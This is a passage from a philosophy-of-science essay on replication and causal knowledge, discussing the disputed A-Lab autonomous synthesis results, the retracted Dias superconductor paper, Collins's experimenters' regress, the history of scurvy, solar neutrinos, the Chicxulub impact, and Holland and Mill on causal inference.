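Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis on social media. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied that December. According to Chemistry World (2024), he posted more data supporting the results and acknowledged that a human could do a better refinement. He wrote that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

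Palgrave, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and their colleagues then examined the results compound by compound. They published their critique in March 2024 as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It covered 43 products, including two that people had finished by hand. The A-Lab team had classed 36 of these as full successes, and the critics found errors in the analysis of 35. In 18 cases the calculated pattern fitted the measured one very badly. In 24, two thirds of the 36, the A-Lab had probably made a disordered compound that chemists already knew. The critics concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

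The main dispute was over disorder. A crystal is disordered when two kinds of atom share the same set of positions more or less at random, instead of each having its own. The calculations used to choose the A-Lab's targets could handle only ordered crystals, so a known disordered compound could appear on the target list as an unknown ordered one.

One of the A-Lab's targets was Mg₃NiO₄, an ordered oxide of magnesium and nickel. The ordered crystal should give an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had no such peak. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide also mix in any proportion, and the spacing of the atoms shifts steadily with the composition. The repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). In the A-Lab's product it was 4.203, about a quarter of the way from the first to the second,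 as expected for a random mixture of three parts magnesium to one part nickel. Chemists have studied such mixtures for many years.

The critics also identified five of the products as known relatives of Naples yellow, a lead and antimony pigment that the ancient Egyptians used. Having to reconstruct the measurements from the published graphs weakened their analysis, and they did not present their alternative identifications as final.

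In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues accepted part of the criticism. They wrote that by "novel" they had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They re-analysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the work. This confirmed 36 successes and left four inconclusive, and they removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected article, retitled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports 36 successes from 57 targets. It also counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target.

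Both sides can therefore be right about many of the powders. If the A-Lab set out to make an ordered oxide and got a familiar disordered one, it met the corrected definition of success, though by the critics' definition it discovered nothing. Szymanski and colleagues found that they could fit each of the 36 patterns satisfactorily only by including the target. This answers the criticism about poor fitting better than the one about disorder, because the target is now allowed to be disordered. The robots followed and revised recipes for 17 days and often got the intended composition, which is still a considerable achievement, but not the discovery of 41 new materials.

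*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, a review published in November 2026, recommends that automated laboratories confirm their products with a second, independent kind of measurement, and count attempted, reported and confirmed compounds separately. For *The Precursor Genome* (2026), a collection of 1,035 samples from Berkeley's A-Lab, human experts checked the automatic identifications and redid those they judged wrong, but still could not reliably identify a small fraction of the substances. Identification problems have also arisen outside Berkeley. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt found that a supposedly new oxide of tantalum and chromium proposed by Microsoft's MatterGen system was a known compound from its training data.

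Nobody had to repeat the A-Lab's syntheses to find these errors. Exact repeats would presumably have produced the same powders, and the same program would have misidentified them in the same way.

### A superconductor and its missing background

In October 2020 Ranga Dias of the University of Rochester and eight co-authors reported in *Nature* that a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen became a superconductor at 288 K (15 °C) under a pressure of 267 gigapascals, about 2.6 million times that of the atmosphere.

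Few laboratories could test Dias's claim, because the test required squeezing a speck of material between the tips of two diamonds. The paper also did not establish the material's exact composition. Mikhail Eremets, whose group in Germany had discovered an earlier superconductor of this type, tried several times to reproduce the result and failed. Each failure was some evidence against the claim, but Dias's defenders could always suppose that Eremets's group had made a slightly different compound.

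Jorge Hirsch, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, examined the published data instead. The main evidence included magnetic measurements, in which most of the signal comes from the equipment around the sample. Researchers subtract this background to see the sample's own small contribution. Hirsch repeatedly asked for the original measurements, and Dias and a co-author released them in late 2021. Hirsch and Dirk van der Marel of the University of Geneva showed that one set of supposedly raw readings split neatly into a smooth curve and a series of equal steps, which should not happen with a voltage measured by an instrument.

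*Nature*'s editors retracted the paper in September 2022, though all nine authors objected. The editors said that the authors had subtracted the background using a non-standard procedure that the paper did not describe, and that this undermined confidence in the magnetic data. In 2024 an investigation for the University of Rochester concluded that Dias had committed research misconduct, including fabricating data, in several papers. Dias has denied wrongdoing.

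The failed replications gave people a reason to look harder and left the paper without independent support, but the data settled the matter. Settling it took almost two years, compared with five weeks for LK-99, chiefly because anyone with a furnace could make LK-99, while only a few specialists could attempt the other compound.

### What laser builders could not write down

Eremets's failures could mean either that there was no effect or that he lacked some skill or information that the Rochester group had. The second explanation is often true, as the British sociologist Harry Collins found when he studied how laboratories learned to build a new kind of laser.

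The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. Canadian defence researchers announced it in 1970, and several British laboratories set out to build their own. Collins interviewed the scientists and reported in "The TEA Set" (1974) that no laboratory had succeeded using written sources alone. The successful ones had all been in contact with someone who had built a working laser, by visiting, telephoning or taking on a member of the other team. Talking to a go-between who understood the design but had never made one work was not enough, and even contact with a successful builder didn't guarantee success.

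Collins called what passed between them tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but cannot fully put into words. For example, the wires from the capacitors, which store the electrical charge, to the electrodes had to be very short, and a builder who arranged the parts as tidily as a circuit diagram suggests would make them too long. People who had copied a working laser had short wires whether or not they knew why the length mattered. So an expert could leave a vital detail out of his instructions in good faith, and another person could learn it without noticing.

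Tacit knowledge of this sort is a reason for caution about failed replications, but it doesn't excuse them indefinitely. The British groups eventually got their lasers working, and they could all tell when they had because the beam could make a block of concrete smoke.

### The experimenters' regress

The laser builders agreed on what a working laser would do before they had one. Collins next asked what happens when scientists don't agree on this. His main case was the search for gravitational waves, the tiny ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced in 1969 that he had detected them as vibrations in large aluminium cylinders. Other physicists built similar detectors in the early 1970s and found nothing.

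To find out whether gravitational waves were reaching the earth at the strength Weber claimed, physicists needed a good detector. To find out whether a detector was good, they had to check that it gave the right result, which meant finding waves if Weber was correct and none if he was not. But they did not yet know whether he was correct. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. He argued that experiment alone could not break it, so scientists end such disputes partly by social means, such as judgements about who is competent.

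The American physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied in "How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress" (1994) that scientists can calibrate their instruments. If a new spectroscope shows the known lines of hydrogen in the right places, people have a reason to trust it on an unknown gas, and that reason doesn't depend on what they find there. *Empirical Precision and Theoretical Depth Across the Sciences* describes how physicists test apparatus piece by piece and groups Franklin with the "new experimentalists", philosophers who study how scientists obtain reliable observations.

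The physicists who doubted Weber had similarly tested their detectors by giving the cylinders small electrical pushes of known size. Their method of analysing the signal picked up these pushes much better than Weber's did. Weber objected that real waves might produce signals of a different shape, which his method suited better. His critics then applied his method to their own data and still found nothing. They also found plain mistakes in his work. Weber had reported that his detector and one in Rochester responded at the same moments, but the two recordings used different time zones, so he had matched events more than four hours apart.

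Collins answered that calibration assumes the artificial push resembles the unknown signal closely enough. He is right, and no calibration can remove that assumption entirely. But the assumption is a separate claim that people can examine, as Weber's critics did when they tried his method. Researchers can therefore find a way out of the apparent circle, though it may take years.

Among the materials cases, LK-99 supports Franklin most clearly, because researchers could check it against known substances. Measurements of pure copper sulphide on the same instruments showed what a structural change looks like, and theory and long experience had already established how a superconductor should behave. The Houston group also avoided the regress without needing any agreement about LK-99. They reproduced most of the original signs before explaining them, so nobody could say they had failed for lack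 of skill.

The regress never arose for ritonavir or the frameworks. Diffraction identifies both crystal forms of the drug and shows a chemist when a framework is the wrong one. As with the concrete that smoked, people recognised success without first settling whether the experimenter was competent. They had difficulty finding out which condition had changed, and calibrating the instruments does not reveal that.

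The 2020 superconductivity claim fits Collins's account better, at least at first. While the argument was about whether other groups had made the right compound, each failure could be blamed on the group that failed. Calibration did not end the argument, because testing a magnetometer, however thoroughly, does not show that the published figures came from it. The argument ended with a check on whether the published numbers could be measurements of the kind the paper described.

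The A-Lab's program had something like the regress built in, because it judged a synthesis by how well its X-ray pattern matched the target's and did too little to check whether a known substance would match as well. If the researchers had first calibrated the program with powders that experts knew to be disordered, they would have seen it misidentify them as ordered compounds. For some relatives of Naples yellow, the X-ray method was also at fault. X-rays are scattered by electrons, and tin and antimony atoms have 50 and 51 of them, so X-rays can hardly distinguish the two. Leeman and colleagues calculated the patterns of the ordered and disordered versions of one such compound and found them almost identical, so a human expert with the same X-ray pattern could not have said which one the robots had made.

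## Can an effect be produced without knowing its cause, or a cause known without producing its effect?

The A-Lab made real powders but misidentified some of them. The British navy made a similar mistake with scurvy, which it prevented on long voyages for about sixty years with a recipe that almost never failed, though nobody knew why it worked. Bacon wrote in I.3 that people cannot produce an effect without knowing its cause. He conceded exceptions such as gunpowder, but those were lucky finds, whereas the navy prevented scurvy on purpose and by rule.

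### Twelve men on the *Salisbury*

Scurvy begins with swollen, rotting gums, spots on the skin and weak knees, and it is fatal if untreated. It is caused by months without vitamin C, which is found in fresh fruit, vegetables and meat but not in most preserved food. *A brief history of vitamin C and its deficiency, scurvy* (Hemilä, 2022) reports that Commodore George Anson left England in 1740 with 1,854 men and returned in 1744 with 188, and that most of the others had died of scurvy.

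James Lind, a surgeon on HMS *Salisbury*, tested six treatments for scurvy in May 1747. According to his own account, reprinted by the American Revolution Institute as *Excerpt from James Lind's A Treatise on Scurvy* (2023), he chose twelve sick men whose cases were as alike as he could manage, kept them in one part of the ship and fed them the same meals. He gave each pair a different daily treatment: cider, diluted sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, a paste of garlic, mustard seed and resins, or two oranges and a lemon. The fruit ran out after six days, but by then one of the men eating it was fit for duty, and the other was well enough to nurse the rest. After a fortnight the men on cider had improved a little. Those on vinegar, sea water or the paste were no better than other patients who had taken only mild laxatives or something to soothe the chest.

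This was a good controlled comparison for its time, but it was small, and Lind gave the sea water to the two worst cases. If the fruit did nothing and the two best recoveries fell at random among the twelve men, both would land in the fruit pair one time in 66, which is close to the odds for Fisher's tea-taster. But Lind would have been just as impressed if both had been in the cider pair or any other, and the chance that both would fall in the same pair is one in eleven. Older reports made the result more convincing. Chick, in *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin*, recalls four ships that sailed for India in 1600. Scurvy killed 105 men on three of them, while the crew of the fourth, who drank lemon juice every day, stayed healthy.

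Lind found a cure for scurvy but was wrong about its cause. Hemilä shows that he blamed damp air above all, not a lack of fruit, and argued at length against Johann Bachstrom, a physician who had given the right explanation in 1734. Lind's reasons were plausible. Besieged towns in the ancient world had held out for months without vegetables, and the ancient writers on war never described the disease. Many Scottish Highlanders ate no greens for half the year and seldom had it. Lind did not know that a tiny amount of vitamin C is enough, or that a healthy person's reserves last for months.

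### The wrong citrus

In 1795 the navy began to issue an ounce of lemon juice a day, with sugar, after two weeks at sea. Chick reports that the naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 men with scurvy in 1780 and a total of two from 1806 to 1810.

Many physicians believed that the acid in lemon juice cured scurvy. In 1800 the naval physician Thomas Trotter wrote to a medical journal that he had cured the disease with crystals of citric acid (*Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid*). He thought the crystals were as good as fresh fruit, and so compact that a ship's supply would fit in a portmanteau. In a postscript he reported a comparison by a naval surgeon, Watherston, in which the men on crystals had returned to duty while others who had started on lemon juice the same day, with milder symptoms, were still on the sick list. But citric acid does not cure scurvy, so something else must have helped the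 men who took the crystals.

Around 1860 the Admiralty replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from the British West Indies. The change looked harmless because people called both juices "lime juice" and thought acid prevented scurvy, and limes are more acidic. Chick and her colleagues tested the two fruits on animals during the First World War. In *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918), they reported that fresh lime juice was about a quarter as strong against scurvy as fresh lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was useless. One monkey developed severe scurvy on a small daily ration of fresh lime juice, and recovered when they replaced it with the same amount of lemon juice. Maciej Cegłowski adds on his blog Idle Words (2010) that the navy's juice had stood in open tanks and passed through copper pipes. Air and copper both destroy vitamin C.

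For fifteen years nobody noticed that lime juice protected sailors less well than lemon juice, because steamships had shortened voyages and scurvy takes four to eight months to appear on a bad diet. In 1875 George Nares led an expedition towards the North Pole, and his crews fell badly ill with scurvy at the end of their first Arctic winter although they had plenty of lime juice. An earlier Arctic ship, the *Investigator*, had left in 1850 and stayed nearly free of scurvy for two years. The Admiralty held an inquiry but could not explain the difference. About forty years later, a researcher went through the records and found that the *Investigator* had carried lemon juice.

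### A wrong theory that made correct predictions

The failure of lime juice led doctors to look for another cause, and they found evidence for one in the Arctic. On an expedition to Franz Josef Land in the 1890s, the explorers on shore ate fresh bear meat, took no lime juice and stayed well. The ship's crew ate canned and salted meat and drank lime juice daily under a doctor's supervision, but they got scurvy and two of them died. The doctor, Reginald Koettlitz, concluded that scurvy came from ptomaines, poisons that bacteria supposedly made in badly preserved meat.

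His reasoning has the form of Mill's method of difference, but the two groups differed in more than the purity of their meat. Fresh meat contains vitamin C, and preserving destroys it. The vitamin was therefore a confounder, and Koettlitz could not have controlled for it because nobody knew it existed.

Vaughan Harley and the expedition's leader, Frederick Jackson, tested the idea on monkeys. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), a medical journal's comment on their work, reports that monkeys fed meat from a newly opened tin stayed free of scurvy, while those fed meat from a tin opened some days before fell ill with what looked like scurvy. A third group, given the older meat with an apple or a banana each day, fell less severely ill. The comment calls this strong support for the poison theory but warns that a few dozen experiments could not settle the matter. According to Idle Words, the monkeys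 died within days, far sooner than scurvy would have killed them.

Robert Falcon Scott took Koettlitz to the Antarctic in 1901. The organisers feared tainted food so much that they refused to send any salt meat and discussed chemical tests for the tins (Armston-Sheret, 2024, *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise*). The medical staff inspected each tin as it was opened, but scurvy still broke out. Scott then put the crew on fresh seal meat, and the disease disappeared, as the poison theory predicted. But he drew the wrong lesson, and for his sledge journey south he had the seal meat boiled repeatedly to make it light enough to pull, which destroyed the vitamin C. All three men on the journey developed scurvy, and Ernest Shackleton nearly collapsed.

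The cause of scurvy became clear once people could produce the disease as well as cure it. In 1907 Axel Holst and Theodor Frölich, who were studying a different illness for the Norwegian government, fed guinea pigs only grain, and the animals developed scurvy. The choice of animal was lucky, because most mammals make their own vitamin C and guinea pigs are among the few that can't. Holst and Frölich could now produce the disease by withholding fresh food and cure it by restoring the food, which is the two-sided test that Bacon required of a form. They found that cabbage, carrots and cranberries all worked against the disease, and that drying or long cooking made the vegetables less effective. Albert Szent-Györgyi isolated the substance responsible in 1928 and showed in 1932 that it cured scurvy in guinea pigs. Guly (2011), in *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic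 exploration*, says that most people accepted the vitamin explanation by about 1920, though some held out until 1932.

Bacon's complaint in II.3, that a man knows a cause imperfectly if he knows it only in certain materials, applies to the navy. Its surgeons knew that lemon juice, prepared as theirs was, prevented scurvy. Decades of success were excellent evidence for that, but no evidence for the belief that the acid was responsible, which the surgeons relied on when they changed the fruit. Someone who knows about the vitamin can tell before anyone falls ill that seal meat, watercress and sprouted beans will work as substitutes and dried cabbage won't. Doctors in Serbia cured mild scurvy with sprouted haricot beans during the First World War.

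### What anaesthetists know

Like the navy, anaesthetists still produce an effect without fully knowing its cause. Since William Morton demonstrated ether in 1846, doctors have made hundreds of millions of people unconscious and woken them again. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton noticed that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, the less of it a patient needs. This suggested that the drugs act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. Researchers later turned to ion channels, proteins in those membranes that carry the cells' signals by letting charged particles through. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* notes that it is still unclear which of the many targets matter most.

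Researchers have recently come closer to explaining how general anaesthesia works. Weill Cornell Medicine's *Demystifying the Molecular Mechanisms of General Anesthesia* describes an experiment on how sevoflurane, an inhaled anaesthetic, affects a sodium channel from a marine bacterium. The channel works much like the human one but is simple enough to crystallise. X-ray images showed the drug in a small pocket beside the pore, where it keeps the channel inactive. When the researchers changed a single amino acid in the pocket, the drug no longer bound properly and lost this effect. Because the original and altered channels differed only in that amino acid, the experiment shows how sevoflurane holds this channel inactive. It doesn't show whether the same action makes a person unconscious, which can't be tested on a bacterium.

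Other researchers have looked for something that all anaesthetics have in common. Trafton's *Three anesthesia drugs all have the same effect in the brain* describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of propofol, ketamine and dexmedetomidine, which act on three different chemical systems. The researchers played tones to animals and measured how long their brain activity took to settle afterwards. It settles quickly in a waking brain, but under each of the three drugs it became unstable in the same way, and the measurement did not show which drug an animal had received.

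This looks like a step towards a Baconian form of unconsciousness, present however it is produced. But the drugs may not all produce the same condition. People who no longer respond under ketamine often report vivid experiences when they wake, while people under propofol usually don't. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, argues that neither a lack of response nor a lack of memory proves that a patient had no experience. He cites a trial with 160 healthy men in which activity in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, distinguished people who were aware of their surroundings from people who weren't. It did so under propofol, dexmedetomidine and sevoflurane, but not under a form of ketamine. Both findings can be true, because drugs that destabilise the brain in the same way may differ in their other effects.

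So anaesthetists can reliably produce an effect without being sure exactly what it is. Their practice is much safer than the navy's was because they watch each patient during the operation. They can notice a weak dose within minutes, whereas the navy took months to notice weak lime juice, and by then the ship was in the ice.

### Repeating the same mistake

Repeating a procedure also repeats any confounder built into it. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal gave people ordinary rats to train, telling some that their rats came from a clever strain and others that theirs came from a dull one. The supposedly clever rats learned faster. The difference was real and repeatable, and the strain was a plausible explanation, but the cause was the trainers' own expectations, which presumably affected how they handled the animals.

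Research on psychic powers poses the problem on a larger scale. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported experiments in which people seemed to respond to events that had not happened yet. Three years later he and three colleagues combined ninety such experiments from thirty-three laboratories in fourteen countries. If there were no effect, chance would produce results at least this strong about once in eight billion times. Allan Crossman has suggested treating the field as a control group for science. If psychic powers don't exist, then its positive results show how often careful people using accepted methods find an effect that isn't there.

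Someone who believes in psychic powers will reject the "if", and the statistics can't settle the disagreement. The one-in-eight-billion figure rules out luck, but that leaves both psychic powers and a flaw shared by many of the experiments, and more experiments make either explanation look stronger. Similarly, every laboratory that followed the LK-99 recipe and got copper sulphide could also reproduce the drop in resistance.

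A better approach is to vary the suspected flaw, in this case the experimenter. Marilyn Schlitz, who believed that people can sense someone staring at them over a video link, had repeatedly found the effect, measured by how much they sweated. Richard Wiseman, a sceptic, had repeatedly failed to find it. In a joint experiment published in 1997, they used the same laboratory, equipment and procedure, and each tested half of the participants. Schlitz found a significant effect and Wiseman found none. If staring were the cause, it should not have mattered which of them did it. Neither could explain the difference. Their third joint experiment, published in 2006, found no effect for either of them, which suggests that chance or some unnoticed slip explained the earlier results.

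### Stars that nobody can build

The converse question is whether someone can know a cause without being able to produce its effect. Astronomers say that the sun shines because hydrogen nuclei in its core fuse into helium. Nobody can make a sun, and Bacon exempted the heavens from his criterion, so what justifies the astronomers' claim?

Four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7 per cent more than the helium nucleus they can form, and in 1920 Arthur Eddington suggested that the missing mass becomes the sun's energy. By the end of the 1930s Hans Bethe and others had worked out the reactions. Physicists could test the theory by measuring neutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything. Each time four hydrogen nuclei become helium, they release about 4.3 × 10⁻¹² joules and two neutrinos. The sun gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so it must make about 9 × 10³⁷ helium nuclei and 1.8 × 10³⁸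 neutrinos every second. By the time the neutrinos reach the earth, they have spread over a sphere with an area of 2.8 × 10²⁷ square centimetres, so about 64 billion should pass through each square centimetre every second.

Raymond Davis began looking for solar neutrinos in the late 1960s, with a tank of cleaning fluid in a South Dakota gold mine. The tank could detect only the more energetic ones, which come mostly from side reactions, and he found about a third of the number that theorists expected. Either the theory of the sun was wrong, or something happened to the neutrinos on the way. Physicists settled this shortly after 2000 with a detector in Canada that could count both the one kind of neutrino that the sun makes and the total of all three kinds. The total agreed with the theory, and about two thirds of the neutrinos had changed kind. In 2014 the Borexino detector in Italy picked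 up neutrinos from the sun's main reaction. Allowing for these changes, its physicists put the number reaching Earth at about 66 billion per square centimetre per second.

The evidence is very strong, and nobody had to produce the effect to get it. No laboratory has produced even the first step of the sun's main fusion reaction, in which two hydrogen nuclei join. That step is so slow that a nucleus in the sun's core waits billions of years for it on average.

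### The asteroid and the decisive trace

The dinosaurs went extinct once, 66 million years ago, so nobody can repeat the event or watch it happen again. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues reported that a thin layer of clay from that time, at Gubbio in Italy, contained about thirty times as much iridium as the rock around it. Iridium is rare in the earth's crust but much more common in asteroids. The team proposed that an asteroid about ten kilometres across had hit the earth and thrown up enough dust to block the sunlight.

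The main rival explanation was a series of enormous volcanic eruptions in India, which had begun before the extinction and continued after it. Since volcanoes can bring up iridium from deep in the earth, the iridium in the clay was not enough to rule them out. Geologists then found quartz grains in the same layer with several sets of fine parallel planes running through them. Quartz gets these marks from an extremely violent shock, and geologists had found them at meteorite craters and nuclear test sites, but not at volcanoes. In 1991 they identified a buried crater about 180 kilometres wide at Chicxulub in Mexico, and later dated it to the time of the extinction.

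The philosopher Carol Cleland uses this case to defend sciences that cannot experiment on their subject. She argued in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method* (2001) that people are wrong to treat these sciences as inferior, and she summarised her view for teachers in a 2012 article for SERC, an American centre for science education. Researchers who study the past propose several explanations for puzzling traces, then search for a "smoking gun", a further trace that one explanation accounts for much better than the others, such as the shocked quartz in the case of the asteroid.

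Cleland uses the philosopher David Lewis's idea of the asymmetry of overdetermination to explain why such traces are usually there to find. An event depends on many conditions together, but it leaves many separate traces, and a few of them are often enough to reveal it. Suppose a boy throws a stone through a window. A small change beforehand, such as a hand on his arm, would have prevented it, but hiding it afterwards would mean sweeping up every splinter, replacing the glass, removing the stone and silencing the neighbours who heard the crash. Historical scientists work from effects back to a cause, so they need to find the right traces, whereas experimenters work from cause to effect and have to control all the other conditions that could spoil the result.

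The philosopher Derek Turner answered in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) that the conclusion doesn't follow, because the traces that exist today may determine what happened even if no one can interpret them. He used the colours of dinosaurs as an example of something we might never know. Five years later, palaeontologists inferred the colours of some feathered dinosaurs from microscopic pigment structures in their fossils. This supports Cleland's optimism in one case, but Turner's logical point stands, because nothing guarantees that the traces of a particular event will survive or that anyone will learn to interpret them. In *Historical geology* (2013) he added that some research on the past does not search for a smoking gun, and that Cleland understates the role of prediction. The asteroid example supports him on prediction, since an impact of that size should have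 left a huge crater and people went looking for it.

The evidence for the impact is also stronger than the evidence that it killed the dinosaurs. In 2010 a group of forty-one scientists reviewed both and concluded that the impact had triggered the extinction. Some geologists still think the eruptions had already weakened many species, and shocked quartz is evidence of the impact but doesn't show how healthy those species were before it.

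### Borrowing from the laboratory

A defender of Bacon's criterion can reply that astronomers and geologists owe their knowledge to people who do produce effects. Geologists could interpret the marks in the quartz because explosions had produced the same marks. Physicists have used particle accelerators to measure several of the sun's later reactions, and neutrinos from nuclear reactors to confirm that neutrinos change kind. Cleland agrees that historical scientists do a great deal of laboratory work to sharpen and interpret the traces they find.

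The reply is partly right. Without those experiments, the quartz would be just an odd mineral. But no experiment with quartz can show that an asteroid hit Mexico, so the evidence for that must come from traces in the ground. Physicists also have to rely on theory for the sun's slow first reaction, though laboratory work on other reactions supports the theory. The criterion therefore applies to many parts of an explanation but not to the whole.

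The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that the best reason to believe in things too small to see is that people can use them as tools. He became convinced that electrons were real when he learned that physicists sprayed them onto a metal ball to change its charge. Nobody can manipulate a galaxy in this way. In a later article on gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light from objects behind them, he concluded that in astrophysics "we can be no more than what van Fraassen calls constructive empiricists", as *Extragalactic Reality Revisited* quotes him. A constructive empiricist accepts that a theory fits what people observe, without believing its claims about things nobody could observe.

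Hacking's doubt applies to the bending of light by distant masses, but not to the asteroid, an ordinary rock that anybody nearby could have seen. Shapere (1993), in *Astronomy and Antirealism*, replied that Hacking's conclusion follows from neither his account of the lenses nor his own philosophy. Sandell (2010), in *Astronomy and Experimentation*, questioned Hacking's starting point and argued that a careful look at what experimenters manipulate shows that astronomers do experiment.

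Later evidence about Hacking's main example also weakens his case. In 1979 astronomers found two quasars, very bright and distant objects, close together in the sky and almost identical. They proposed that these were two images of one quasar, whose light reached us by two routes around a galaxy. If so, any change in brightness in one image should appear in the other after a fixed delay, because one route is longer. In December 1994 one image suddenly dimmed, and the other did the same 417 days later. Its dimming served the same purpose as an experimenter's signal, although nobody had manipulated the quasar.

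### Knowing what would change

Some philosophers have tried to keep the link between causation and human action without requiring that anyone can perform the action. Douglas Gasking, in "Causation and Recipes" (1955), held that a statement about causes is essentially like a recipe. To say that heat makes iron glow is to say that people can make iron glow by heating it. This is close to I.3, in which the cause becomes the rule.

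Gasking knew that people also speak of causes they can't control, such as the melting of polar ice that once raised the sea level. He answered that we can do so because we can produce events of the same sort on a small scale, for example by melting ice in a vessel of water. But to judge whether the small and large events are of the same sort, we must already know which differences matter, and that is itself knowledge of causes. Floating ice leaves the water level unchanged when it melts, whether in a vessel or at sea, while ice that slides in from land raises it. Critics also objected that Gasking's account makes causes depend on human abilities, although ice melted and seas rose long before people existed.

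James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) defines causes by what would happen under an intervention, whether or not a person could carry it out. On this account, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. An intervention sets the value of X in place of X's usual causes. It must affect Y only through X, if at all, and must not be correlated with any other cause of Y. A well-controlled experiment meets the same conditions. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down by hand wouldn't bring one on, so the barometer doesn't cause storms. The moon does cause tides, even though nobody can move it, because the theory of gravity implies that doubling its distance would reduce its tide-raising force to an eighth.

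On this view, knowing a cause means knowing what would have happened if things had been different. That knowledge comes in degrees. A naval surgeon in 1800 could say correctly what would happen if the crew went without lemon juice, but not what would happen if they drank lime juice or ate seal meat. Someone who knows about vitamin C can answer all three questions. Similarly, an astronomer knows more than that the sun shines, because she can say what a star ten times as massive would do. It would shine thousands of times as brightly and use up its fuel in tens of millions of years, while the sun will take about ten billion. She can check this in star clusters, whose members formed together, because old clusters have lost their massive stars and kept the less massive ones.

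The weakness of Woodward's version is that saying what would happen is much easier than making it happen. Koettlitz also had definite answers to such questions. He believed that nobody in a crew that ate only untainted meat would get scurvy, but the voyage showed that he was wrong. An answer that nobody can test directly is therefore only as good as the evidence for the theory behind it. For the moon that evidence is overwhelming, since the same law describes falling stones, planets and spacecraft. Nobody has a comparable theory of how communities of animals respond to disaster, so it is much harder to say how the dinosaurs would have fared if the asteroid had missed.

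## Why can two societies not be compared as two samples can?

The counterfactual is what would have happened without a supposed cause. Nobody can observe the world that the asteroid missed, and Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, shows that the same difficulty arises with every cause, even a light switch.

Take any unit, such as a bar of steel, a schoolchild or a country. Let Y(1) be the result if the unit undergoes the supposed cause, and Y(0) the result if it doesn't. The effect of the cause on that unit is

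Y(1) − Y(0)

A unit either undergoes the cause or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. One of his examples is a child who spends a year on a new arithmetic course. Her test score afterward is Y(1), but nobody can find out Y(0), the score she would have had after a year of the ordinary course.

The formula also shows that an effect is always a difference from some alternative. The size of a tariff's effect depends on whether the alternative is no tariff, a lower one or a ban on imports.

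### How laboratories fill in the missing number

People avoid the problem with a light switch by looking at the room with the switch off and then with it on. This relies on two assumptions that Holland calls temporal stability and causal transience. Temporal stability means that the room would be just as dark with the switch off whenever they looked. Causal transience means that having had the switch off earlier doesn't affect the room now. The test would be unreliable if the light had been flickering by itself all evening.

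The sled on its track meets both conditions once the scientists have fixed everything that matters. Steel doesn't, because quenching changes its structure, so scientists can't then use the same bar to find out how it would have turned out in a slow furnace. Lu and colleagues instead cut their cylinders from the same grade of steel and heated them alike, so that they could use the hardness of one to estimate what another's would have been if cooled the same way. Holland calls this assumption unit homogeneity. Nobody can prove it, because it concerns a result that nobody observed, but careful preparation can make it very believable.

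None of these assumptions holds for a country. Britain changed between 1840 and 1850. After ten years of a tariff, a country has factories that can't survive without it and politicians who depend on the factories' owners, so repealing it doesn't take the country back to where it started. No two countries are alike enough for one to stand in for the other.

Holland's other way round the problem is statistical. Researchers give up on the single unit and estimate the average effect over many:

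T = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here E means the average over the whole population. Assigning units to the cause at random makes the two groups alike on average apart from the cause, so the difference between their results estimates T. The units don't have to resemble one another. But Holland warns that if the effect varies greatly from unit to unit, T may be irrelevant to the particular unit of interest. A government considering a tariff, for example, wants to know the effect on its own country.

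### Do tariffs make nations rich?

Mill discussed the same difficulty in 1843, in the last book of *A System of Logic*, using tariffs as his example. People in Britain then argued that keeping out foreign goods must make a nation rich, because England had kept them out and flourished. Mill was answering people who had heard that Bacon taught mankind to follow experience, and who thought that by handling political facts as a chemist handles chemicals "they are showing themselves true Baconians". He replied that no chemist since Bacon would have accepted such reasoning.

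Mill also applies Bacon's own complaint to students of politics. He writes that they had pursued experiments of fruit almost to the exclusion of experiments of light, asking whether a particular law or form of government was beneficial before they knew how laws and governments produce their effects. But Mill's argument also counts against Bacon, who expected his method to cover politics.

Mill gives his opponent every advantage by imagining an inquirer who understands experimental reasoning and knows every recorded fact of history. Mill then tries each experimental method in turn.

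The method of difference requires two nations alike in climate, people, habits, opinions and laws, except that one has a higher tariff. If that nation were richer, this would prove that the tariff had made it so. Mill says that such a pair cannot be found and is impossible even in theory, because two nations that agreed in everything except their commercial policy "would agree also in that". A tariff has causes, so if only one nation has it, something else must differ too, such as the interests of its manufacturers or the opinions of its voters. That difference also has causes, and the difference or its causes may affect wealth independently of the tariff.

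A country's circumstances help to decide its tariff, whereas a metallurgist chooses how fast each cylinder cools regardless of the cylinder's properties. This is Mill's strongest point, because it would hold even if there were a million countries to compare.

Holland's notation shows how much damage this can do. If the tariff has the same effect T everywhere, the observed gap between countries with and without it is

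observed gap = T + (the gap there would have been without any tariffs)

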